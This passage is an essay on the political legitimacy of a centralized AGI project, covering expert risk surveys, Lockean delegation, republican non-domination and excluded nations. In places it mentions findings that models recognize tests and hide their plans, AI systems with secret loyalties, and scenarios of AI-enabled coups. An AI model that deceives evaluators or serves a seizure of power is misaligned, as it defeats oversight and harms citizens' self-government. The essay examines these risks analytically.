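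The evidence has also changed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some people used to call for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. The findings about models that recognize tests and hide their plans do not give a probability of takeover, but officials can show them to the public as evidence beyond forecasters' judgment.

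*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, replaces the flat rejection with a sliding scale. An intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A centralized project would almost certainly have the first two, since it would respond to anticipated harm and shut down careful developers along with reckless ones, and a project created by emergency decree would have all three.

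### How far the estimates differ

Disagreement among experts would matter less if the project were a good idea on every expert's estimate. In the planner's example, the project halves the risk of takeover but adds 7 percentage points to the risk of autocracy. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project lowers the total risk only when the risk of takeover without it is above 14 percent.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting world events, tried to persuade each other about existential risk. Few changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Three surveys provide more recent figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a question asked in 2023. *Survey of AI safety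 leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.25–12% |
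| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | about 0–1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | – |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 14–50% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

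These questions are about different outcomes, and extinction is narrower than takeover, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that a planner could get either recommendation by choosing which experts to ask. About three quarters of the safety leaders gave estimates at or above the 14 percent line, while about three quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates below it.

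It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Critics of the safety leaders' survey pointed out that people attend a summit on existential risk because they already worry about it, and one critic guessed that the guest list represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was also self-selected, and its average estimate before the event was about 50 percent. But Field found that many AI experts know a lot about machine learning and have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, so some low estimates may come from people who have barely considered the arguments.

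According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), by Karen Kornbluh, the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano warned in the autumn of 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano is well placed to judge, but a government would still have to decide whether "meaningful" means 2 percent or 20 percent.

The 2026 panel also gave some support to fears of autocracy. The median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This suggests that the planner's 5 percent estimate of the risk of autocracy without a project could be too low, although an authoritarian government is not necessarily entrenched and the question did not mention centralization.

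### Cremer and Kemp on the experts' values

Even if experts agreed on every probability, someone would still have to decide how much worse one catastrophe is than the other. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who were working at research centres in the field, argued that experts on existential risk are unusual in how they make this judgment. They describe a dominant "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism (the view that exploring enhanced, posthuman forms of life is valuable), total utilitarianism (the view that the total amount of well-being should be maximized), and strong longtermism (the view that the far future should take priority over the present in some decisions).

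Few people hold all three views. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind, and total utilitarians are a small subset of those. Ninety percent of respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. The combination also leads to odd judgments. One influential definition counts any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life at today's level of technology in the same category as extinction.

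Such values could easily tilt the planner's comparison. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives may consider extinction far worse than a tyranny that people eventually escape. The public's view is less settled. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite a study in which 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A planner who claims to speak for the public's values could find support for quite different weightings of extinction.

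Cremer and Kemp also fear that the field will recommend harmful responses. Their main example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about technologies that could destroy civilization by default. One remedy he discusses is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily use such a proposal, and they cite a long history of governments abusing emergency powers. They also complain that the field prefers developing dangerous technologies carefully to trying to stop them. This criticism applies directly to a centralized project, which would build AGI itself.

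The charge has limits, since an unrepresentative view may still be correct, as Cremer and Kemp concede, and people who aren't transhumanists can also fear being killed by a machine. The field also pays more attention to autocracy than it used to. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort put into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while on average they leaned slightly against putting more effort into the risk from misaligned AI. A planner who cites this group's 25 percent figure should also report these preferences.

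Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on the field's recommendations before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups can outperform more uniform groups whose members are individually better at solving problems. This research is a doubtful basis for letting an assembly estimate the chance that alignment fails. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public put the chance of a major AI-driven accident or attack by 2050 at 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters, and there is no reason to think the public is right. The case for an assembly is much stronger when it is deciding which catastrophe people would rather risk, since experts have no special knowledge of that.

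### What citizens would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley try to justify prevention without relying on unusual values. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and they count only people's normal concern for their own lives. Agencies estimate what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, for instance by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure is about $7 million for each death prevented.

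Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by only 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the expected saving among 330 million Americans is

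0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 lives

At $7 million each, that is worth about $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. The package passes comfortably, and the authors think its true effect would be about five times as large.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that doubts about expert forecasts justify doing nothing. The case for the package does not depend on whether the risk from AI is 3 percent or 25 percent, because a tiny reduction in risk is enough to justify the cost. However, the package's AI component is modest, at up to $10 billion for research on safety and governance. Taxpayers would have to fund it, but it would not require anyone to stop developing AI.

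Shulman and Thornley reject policies that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A democratic government that adopted such a policy would lose the support of most of its citizens, and they also see clear moral objections to it. They say longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences and seek more spending only by persuading people to want it.

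A planner might apply the same calculation to the centralized project. If a takeover would kill half the population, cutting its probability by 10 points would save 16.5 million American lives on average, worth about $115 trillion at $7 million each. That is several times the country's annual output, so it cannot be what citizens would pay. Agencies derive these per-life figures from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the method stops making sense for risks a thousand times larger.

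The costs are even harder to estimate, because no labour market shows how much extra pay people demand for a 7-point higher chance of living under a permanent dictatorship. Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and many citizens are morally committed to self-government. An agency could only find out how much they value it by asking them.

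Gatekeeping regulation is easier to assess than the centralized project. Its main drawbacks are delays and compliance costs, which agencies routinely estimate, and it could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if the delays were short enough. Long delays would do more harm, since they could hold back cures for diseases as well as dangerous systems. The centralized project needs a different justification because its largest drawback is a risk to the political system through which citizens would normally object to a policy that does too much harm.

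## Whether an elected government may accept the risk for its own citizens

An elected government has a better claim than any planner to impose this risk, because citizens chose it to make hard decisions and can vote it out. The hardest case for critics is a government that campaigns on creating a centralized project, publishes the planner's figures and wins. The legislature then passes a law setting up the project, and the courts uphold it. On Estlund's account, citizens who still object have a much weaker complaint. Three arguments suggest that winning the election is still not enough to justify imposing the risk.

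### Locke on delegated power

John Locke (1689) argued in his *Second Treatise* that a legislature cannot transfer its power to others because the people have only delegated that power to it. They authorized it "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Read strictly, this would forbid the legislature to let the project's board write any binding rules, though on a looser reading the objection applies only if the board ends up governing the country.

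Locke also argued that people cannot give a government arbitrary power over their lives, because nobody has such power over their own life or anyone else's, and nobody can transfer more power than they have. He thought people who submitted to such power would be worse off than with no government at all, because one man who commands 100,000 others is far more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately. He mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. A critic could make the same objection to a public that creates an autocrat to escape from competing AI developers.

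The planner can quote Locke too. He thought the first duty of a legislature was to preserve society and, as far as possible, everyone in it, and a legislature that ignored a 20 percent risk of AI takeover would hardly be doing that. (He also let executives act outside the law in emergencies, which is a separate defence.)

Historical practice counts against the strict reading. Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, reviewed the political theory and legal practice that shaped the US Constitution and found that broad delegations of legislative power were common. James Wilson, a founder, wrote that the people could delegate lawmaking for a certain period and under conditions. He described representation as a chain between the people and those who govern them that could have several links as long as it stayed strong and visible. Benjamin Franklin thought legislatures should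 generally not delegate their power but could do so in particular cases.

The most extreme delegation Mortenson and Bagley discuss is an act of 1539 that gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statutes. Wilson conceded that even this act was not, strictly speaking, unconstitutional. The jurist William Blackstone thought it would have been fatal to English liberty if Parliament had not repealed it under Henry's successor.

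Modern American courts are also lenient about delegation, requiring only that a statute give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Federalist Society's *An Empty Attack on the Nondelegation Doctrine*, a reply to Mortenson and Bagley, acknowledges that the Supreme Court has long upheld every delegation it has tested this way.

However, according to Wurman's (2020) summary in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, even the defenders of broad delegation accept that a legislature may delegate its power but may not *alienate* it, which means giving it away for good. Parliament had only delegated its power to Henry, since it could still meet and repeal the act. A legislature that authorizes a centralized AI project may be unable to tell in advance whether it is delegating its power or alienating it. It could keep the right to repeal the law and later find that the project was strong enough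 to ignore the repeal. In the planner's example, the 7 percentage points that the project adds to the risk of autocracy are, in effect, the chance that a delegation turns into an alienation.

### Binding later majorities

People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they might win the next one. A majority that takes away that chance undermines its own claim to be obeyed. This is one reason for the traditional British rule that no Parliament can bind its successors. Locke worried that monarchs and members of permanent assemblies come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. He worried less about assemblies whose members go back to being ordinary subjects, because they have to live under the laws they made.

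The principle needs careful wording, because nearly every grave decision binds later majorities to some extent. Voters who come to regret a war cannot bring back the soldiers who died in it. Constitutions also bar majorities from some actions, such as banning opposition newspapers. A more plausible rule is that a majority may not remove the means by which later majorities could replace their rulers and repeal their laws. Press protections satisfy this rule because they help keep those means working.

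The planner has a good answer, because an AI takeover would also end majority rule. In the planner's example, later majorities have a 75 percent chance of escaping both catastrophes without the project and a 78 percent chance with it. Someone who cared only about the survival of self-government should therefore vote for centralization.

Critics can resist this conclusion only by treating the rule as a limit on what a majority may do, rather than a goal for it to promote. Most people treat justice as such a limit when they say a judge may not knowingly convict an innocent person, even to prevent two wrongful convictions elsewhere. But the limit becomes harder to defend as the benefit of breaking it grows. If the project cut the risk of takeover from 50 percent to 5 percent, many people who had opposed it on principle would probably change their minds.

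Creating a risk that someone will abolish elections is also different from abolishing them. Almost any increase in executive power makes autocracy slightly more likely, so a ban on every such risk would prevent governments from functioning. A rise in that risk from 5 to 12 percent is far outside the normal range, but the rule against entrenchment sets no upper limit for that range.

### Power that nobody abuses

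Both of these arguments would be much weaker if citizens could be sure that the project's leaders would never seize power. But the theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit, a republican in the ancient Roman tradition, implies that citizens could lose freedom even then. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent one.

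Pettit contrasts his view of freedom with that of Isaiah Berlin, who compared having a free choice to standing in front of several open doors. Pettit points out that a doorkeeper might be able to shut any of the open doors whenever he likes, so that anyone who walks through does so only because he allows it. Roman writers made the same point about the slave of a kindly master, and Pettit applies it to an employee whose boss can fire her at will. By his test, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

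If the AI project became strong enough to overrule the legislature but its board never did so, the outcome would count as a success in the planner's table. On Pettit's view, citizens would have lost some of their freedom as soon as the board gained that power, because from then on they would govern themselves only with its permission. If this outcome had a probability of 30 percent, then 30 points of the planner's 78 percent chance of avoiding both catastrophes would come from cases in which citizens had lost some of their freedom in this way.

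Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that in contemporary republican thought any degree of it reduces a person's freedom somewhat. The degree depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful to interfere. The project could therefore reduce citizens' freedom by making a seizure of power easier, even if the seizure were far from certain to succeed.

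Critics of republican theory reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. *Freedom and Domination* (2024) discusses this objection and asks whether people who fear uncontrolled power are responding to a fact about their situation or are just too averse to risk. If only probability matters, the planner's table leaves nothing out. A republican could answer that the probability depends on the character of people citizens cannot inspect, and on successors nobody has chosen. This is a sensible reason to fear unchecked power, but it treats that power mainly as a source of risk, which is a weaker claim than Pettit's.

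Pettit does not oppose strong governments, but he notes that any state able to protect people from one another is probably also able to dominate them, so people need protection from the state too. When citizens share control of their government, those who lose a vote can regard the result as bad luck rather than subjection to someone else's will. A centralized project could meet this standard if citizens kept control of it after it succeeded. Republicans also have reason to fear an AI takeover, which would leave people with no control.

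*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) connects domination with risk. In one of its opening cases, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars and threw rocks at them to protest trials on their streets. One protester's ten-year-old son had nearly been hit. The residents could at least ask elected officials to stop the trials, and the officials could have done so. If an AI project became more powerful than the government, citizens would lose even that option.

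### War, nuclear weapons and central banks

The best reply to all three arguments is that democracies already delegate equally grave decisions. Legislatures authorize wars that kill thousands of people who voted against them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve terms of up to fourteen years and can push the country into recession without consulting voters. Citizens who dislike these arrangements generally accept that they have been outvoted, and one can fairly ask why AI should be different.

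Whether an elected government may accept the risk for its own citizens depends on whether the decision can be reversed, which checks remain afterward, and whether the people who receive the power could become more powerful than those who gave it to them.

| Delegated power | Can people reverse a bad decision? | Which checks remain? | Could the delegate outgrow its principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | They can end the war, but the deaths are permanent | Budgets, elections, protests | Sometimes, if enough soldiers cooperate |
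| Nuclear command | No | Very few before a launch | Not by using the weapons alone |
| Central banking | Mostly, though recessions do lasting harm | The legislature can change the bank's powers | No |
| Centralized AI project | Only while the checks on it still work | Depends on the design | Possibly |

Nuclear command is the hardest comparison for critics of centralized AI control to answer. A launch is as irreversible as anything humans can do, and a president might have only minutes to decide. Anyone who accepts this arrangement seems to have accepted a worse risk than a carefully supervised AI project would pose. But some people may accept it only out of resignation, since American voters never approved it directly, and a critic could consistently object to both the nuclear arrangement and the AI project.

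But nuclear weapons are of little use for ruling a country. A president cannot use them to collect taxes, win a lawsuit or find out who is organizing a protest, and loses command of them when the term ends. Locke described a similar limit on military power. A general can order a soldier to almost certain death and hang him for refusing, but cannot take a penny of his money, because the general's power exists only to preserve the army. A central bank, likewise, cannot use interest rates to run the courts. Such limits are much harder to impose on AGI, which by definition can do nearly all kinds of work.

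The comparison with armies supports the planner's case better. Democracies keep armies even though an army could overthrow the government. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If the same were true of the people who would have to carry out an AI project's orders, the planner could reasonably treat the project as another dangerous institution that a democracy tolerates.

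A government project also lacks a restraint that applies to private ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that a government starts with far more force than any company on its territory, so it can monitor a company that is becoming too powerful and take it over. No larger domestic body can do the same to a government that runs the project itself.

### When rulers no longer need people

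The restraint on armies works only while governments need the help of people who can refuse. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the theory of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect rights, and one that is too strong suppresses everyone else.

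Bullock and colleagues think this balance depends partly on technology. They cite research suggesting that manufacturing jobs made democracy more likely because industrial workers could mobilize in large numbers and were hard to suppress. AGI could have the opposite effect by making workers less necessary.

Centralized AI control could also remove officials' discretion. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them perfectly. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall a software update that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty intersections. Perfectly enforcing a law against insulting the president would be much worse than the nuisance of perfectly enforced traffic rules. Bullock and colleagues expect that if AGI is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in decentralized control, very few people will end up making the decisions.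 They consider this incompatible with the institutions of a free society.

The paper also describes large benefits. AI officials could be more consistent than human ones, treat poor taxpayers more fairly, and carry out a legislature's wishes more reliably. But an official who always carries out instructions is an improvement only when the instructions are legal. The paper warns that if AGI spreads quickly among private groups, the state could become too weak to govern, so keeping AI decentralized does not guarantee freedom either.

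*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how an elected leader could exploit a project that voters had approved. In one scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gains sole access to AI systems with superhuman skill in persuasion, law and political strategy. His party wins landslide victories. He uses the systems to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents, then carries out a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. His first steps are lawful, and he never has to persuade an army to join him.

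Automating the army would make a coup easier still. Forethought describes a scenario in which robot soldiers are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. A leader would need to control only some of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other units from intervening. A government that earned most of its revenue from AI would also depend less on taxpayers and might be less accountable to its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues often are.

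Nobody outside a single project could reliably check its AI systems for the secret loyalties that Hadshar and Davidson feared, and any AI systems the project itself used to check them might have secret loyalties too.

These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they assume AI far more capable than any that existed in early 2025. Forethought thinks safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them started early enough. It suggests dividing control of autonomous weapons among many officers, prohibiting the weapons from firing on citizens, and using AI from several independent projects to develop the weapons. A country with only one project could adopt the first two measures but not the third.

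Less dramatic advances could also make a coup easier. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such abilities reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. The post predicts that other developers will catch up, which would at least keep any one group from having sole access to these tools. A centralized project would exist partly to stop others from catching up, so its advantage could last much longer.

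### Ordinary and constitutional mandates

An ordinary mandate allows a government to make policy under the existing rules until voters choose another government. A constitutional mandate allows it to change those rules, including who makes the laws and how people can remove those lawmakers. Most democracies make constitutional changes harder to pass than ordinary laws, for example by requiring a larger majority or a referendum. Locke justified the distinction by arguing that only the people can decide what form their government takes.

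Some critics argue that a centralized AI project needs a constitutional mandate, even if the law creating it only sets up an agency and pays for data centres. If the agency could eventually replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation restrains the government, the law could change the form of government without amending the constitution. Voters who trust the current leaders also may not have agreed to give the same power to their successors. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

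The higher standard has a milder version of the universal veto's drawback, since slightly more than a third of voters can block a change that needs two thirds of the vote. This objection is serious when the danger is close and the evidence for it is good. It is less serious if the government can reduce the risk another way under an ordinary mandate. Gatekeeping regulation may be one such way, since an agency that can only test and block AI systems is unlikely to become too powerful for the legislature to control.

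A government could also try to design a project that needs only an ordinary mandate. Forethought tentatively recommends that any AGI project operate under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. This resembles Wilson's idea of delegating power for a fixed period. But an expiry date helps only if the legislature can still enforce it. Enforcing it would probably require technical staff who do not answer to the project and a physical means of shutting the project down, such as control over its electricity supply.

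Even a constitutional mandate would have limits. Locke thought that people could not give anyone arbitrary power over themselves, however many agreed. Pettit holds that someone who freely accepts a master is still dominated. A large majority could therefore approve a project with strong checks, but only if it kept the power to end the project later.

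## The claims of nations outside the project

A country's voters, however large their majority, can authorize a centralized project only on their own behalf. By Locke's reasoning that people can delegate only the power they have, American voters cannot give a project's board the right to govern Kenyans. Kenyans would have no vote on the project and no way to remove the politicians who created it, but they could suffer as much as anyone if the project lost control of an AGI or used one to rule.

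Governments regularly make decisions that affect foreigners. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Latin America often pay more, and hardly anyone thinks those borrowers should help choose its governors. Nations excluded from an AGI project need to explain why it is different from such decisions.

### The all-affected and all-subjected principles

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must have the approval of all. The political theorist Robert Goodin defends a demanding version that would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. By that standard, no national vote could authorize an AGI project. Milder versions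 would give affected people a right to speak, or only require decision makers to review the effects on them.

Countries that do not build advanced AI could be among those it affects most. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. Companies that moved telemarketing and IT work to those countries might bring it home and automate it. They also cite Myanmar, where the share of people online rose from under 1 percent in 2011 to about 44 percent in 2020. The internet brought information and jobs, but people also used the new platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence.

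If influence should match what is at stake, countries outside the project might even deserve extra votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects them compared with others. Under this rule, a call-centre worker in Manila whose job is at risk from AGI could have more say over the project than a retired Californian.

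David Miller doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), he observes that a hiring decision greatly affects the candidates, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can only demand that the committee consider them fairly. Miller thinks the same usually holds when a decision made elsewhere affects our interests. We can insist that the decision-makers give those interests due weight, and sometimes that they hear us, but only rarely that they let us vote.

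Miller finds the *all-subjected principle* more plausible, which gives a say to people who have to obey a body's decisions, normally under threat of force. People living under someone else's rules risk being dominated, and a vote gives them some protection. Goodin replies that this principle is hardly narrower, because states now claim the power to punish terrorism and drug trafficking anywhere in the world, which makes almost everyone subject to many countries' laws. Miller answers that subjection has to shape a person's life by opening some options and closing others. An American law against drug trafficking does not shape the life of a Norwegian who would never consider trafficking drugs.

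A centralized project that stopped other countries from building advanced AI would probably pass Miller's test. At first the ban would matter far more in China or France than in Malawi, which could not afford to train a frontier system anyway. But if AGI came to do most of the world's work, every country would depend on a technology that only the project could supply. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. For a project this powerful, the two principles would cover nearly the same people.

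### Sovereignty, self-determination and domination

Excluded nations can also appeal to international law. The United Nations Charter is based on the sovereign equality of states, and sovereignty normally includes deciding what research and industry to allow at home. A foreign ban on training AI would override that decision.

Self-determination is a claim that belongs to peoples rather than governments. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples may freely determine their political status, and that a lack of political or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The project's founders would come close to using that pretext if they left other peoples out because they expected to govern AI more wisely. But many governments do not represent their people. Giving Eritrea's rulers a vote on AGI would not give Eritreans one, so an autocracy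 that appeals to sovereignty has a weaker case than a democracy.

Pettit has extended his ideal of freedom as non-domination to relations between states. Weak states have always lived beside strong ones, but they usually have some protection. They can ally with a rival power, withhold something the stronger state needs, or make an occupation too difficult to sustain. An AGI project that could disarm other militaries without bloodshed and automate nearly all its work, as Forethought thinks possible, would leave them with none of these options.

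In *Who Should Decide?*, the philosopher Laura Valentini (2024) explains what may be wrong with such a change without relying on either principle of inclusion. As an Italian living in Britain, she had no vote in the 2016 Brexit referendum or in that year's American presidential election. The American result probably mattered more to her, but being left out of the referendum troubled her more, for two reasons. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American presidency is impractical. The residents had also moved to Britain on terms that the referendum could suddenly withdraw.

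Excluded nations could make a similar complaint. They disarmed, joined alliances and opened their markets when no state or group of states could govern all the others. A project that gained that ability would have changed the terms on which they made those choices, without asking them. Whether it could feasibly have asked them is harder to settle, and supporters of central control rely heavily on the claim that it could not.

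### Terms of the Intelsat-style plan

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought in January 2026, shows what a fairly generous plan would offer outsiders. The nine founding members would be the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of semiconductors (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China and all other countries could become ordinary members by buying equity and accepting the rules, though existing members could vote to refuse them.

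Members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a country would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and would have to accept oversight to confirm that the model could not automate AI research. The treaty sorts other countries by whether they respect the same limit.

| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Countries not in good standing |
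|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Invest, and train large models only with approval | Train no large models without approval, and commit no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | – |
| Technology | Access to models, trade in AI products and the right to buy frontier chips | Cheap, restricted access to models and trade in AI products | No AI-related trade |
| Money | Profits in proportion to investment | Part of the 10 percent of equity reserved for countries in good standing | None |
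| Sovereignty | A promise not to use AI to violate it | The same promise | No promise |

The project itself would decide who was in good standing, and only members would have influence over its decisions. The oddest term is the promise to respect sovereignty, which the plan offers as a reward even though states already owe that respect to one another. A country that trained its own large model would lose that reward along with its trade.

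The nine founders have about 768 million people between them, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026. The UN projection reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the world total at 8.301 billion that July.

768 million ÷ 8,301 million ≈ 9.3 percent

About 7.5 billion people live outside the nine founding countries. India has nearly twice as many people as the founders combined, but it would qualify for only about 1 percent of the equity if it stayed in good standing without joining. It would get that share free, though, while the founders would have to pay for theirs.

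MacAskill calls the plan's founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. He defends it on grounds of feasibility. The United States leads in AI and would presumably refuse to have China as a founder or to accept a worldwide democratic project. If other countries demanded too much, it might build AGI alone, leaving even the other eight founders without a say.

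This may be a good reason for outsiders to prefer the nine-country plan to an American monopoly, but it is a much worse reason for the American government to give. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return the child only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A family friend could give the same advice in good faith, but the kidnapper himself makes the second premise true. Valentini could not blame the United States for failing to hold a worldwide election, because no government could organize one. But refusing to share control is a choice, so a country that refuses cannot present its refusal as a constraint outside its control.

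The plan's promises to outsiders would also be hard to enforce. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres in case the United States tried to seize them, but outsiders would not. The original Intelsat offers outsiders some encouragement. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a commitment to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. But as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the Americans needed some foreign cooperation because a global satellite network required ground stations abroad. The Soviet Union was also free to start a rival system, which it did in 1971. MacAskill's draft also requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, but by then the project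 might not need anything from the countries it had left out.

### Counting the people represented

Forethought has another argument for a small coalition. If the first AGI project might become a world government, the most important thing is to keep one person from controlling it. Going from a single ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. With current populations, the steps are

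from 1 person to 768 million: log₁₀(768,000,000) ≈ 8.9

from 768 million to 8.3 billion: log₁₀(8,301 ÷ 768) ≈ 1.0

so the nine-country coalition would already have achieved almost nine tenths of the possible gain.

The calculation is correct, but orders of magnitude are a strange way to measure representation. Giving women the vote roughly doubles an electorate, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. A dictator who takes on one equal partner makes the same gain. Near the end of apartheid, white South Africans were about one eighth of their country's population, so letting everyone vote was a gain of only 0.9 orders. A measure that makes these reforms look minor leaves out most of what people care about when they demand a vote.

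Forethought is counting moral diversity, which it considers important for a good long-term future. A second million voters will probably add fewer new moral outlooks than the first million did, so a measure with diminishing returns makes some sense. But it also matters who the voters are. The founding group has no members from Africa, South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, and people there probably hold views that are rare among the founders. They also have interests of their own, and a politician in Berlin or Tokyo will not lose office for neglecting Nigeria, however morally diverse German and Japanese voters are.

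The figure of 768 million is also generous, because the United States would hold a majority of the votes, so a government representing 4.2 percent of humanity could decide most questions alone. The founders' share of the world's population is also shrinking. INED's *Projections by countries*, which reproduces UN estimates, shows the six most populous founders falling from 8.7 percent of the world's people in 2025 to 7.6 percent in 2050.

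Forethought adds that most beings whose interests count are animals, future people or possible digital minds, and that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent them. This is true, but it is a poor reason to exclude people who can vote.

A more serious worry is that global democracy might bring autocracy closer. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a project, only 31 percent did. This is some evidence for caution about giving every government an equal role. However, people who want a strong leader at home may be the least willing to accept a foreign one, and the survey did not ask about that. Concern for democracy also doesn't explain the list of founders. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all elect their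 governments but are not on it, because the founders were chosen for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry.

### Consent under threat of exclusion

If most countries accepted good standing, MacAskill could say that they had authorized the arrangement after all. Whether that was true would depend on what would have happened to them if they had refused.

International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. When governments negotiated that rule in Vienna in the late 1960s, many developing countries wanted it to cover economic pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A country that signed an AI control treaty to avoid losing trade would therefore almost certainly be legally bound by it.

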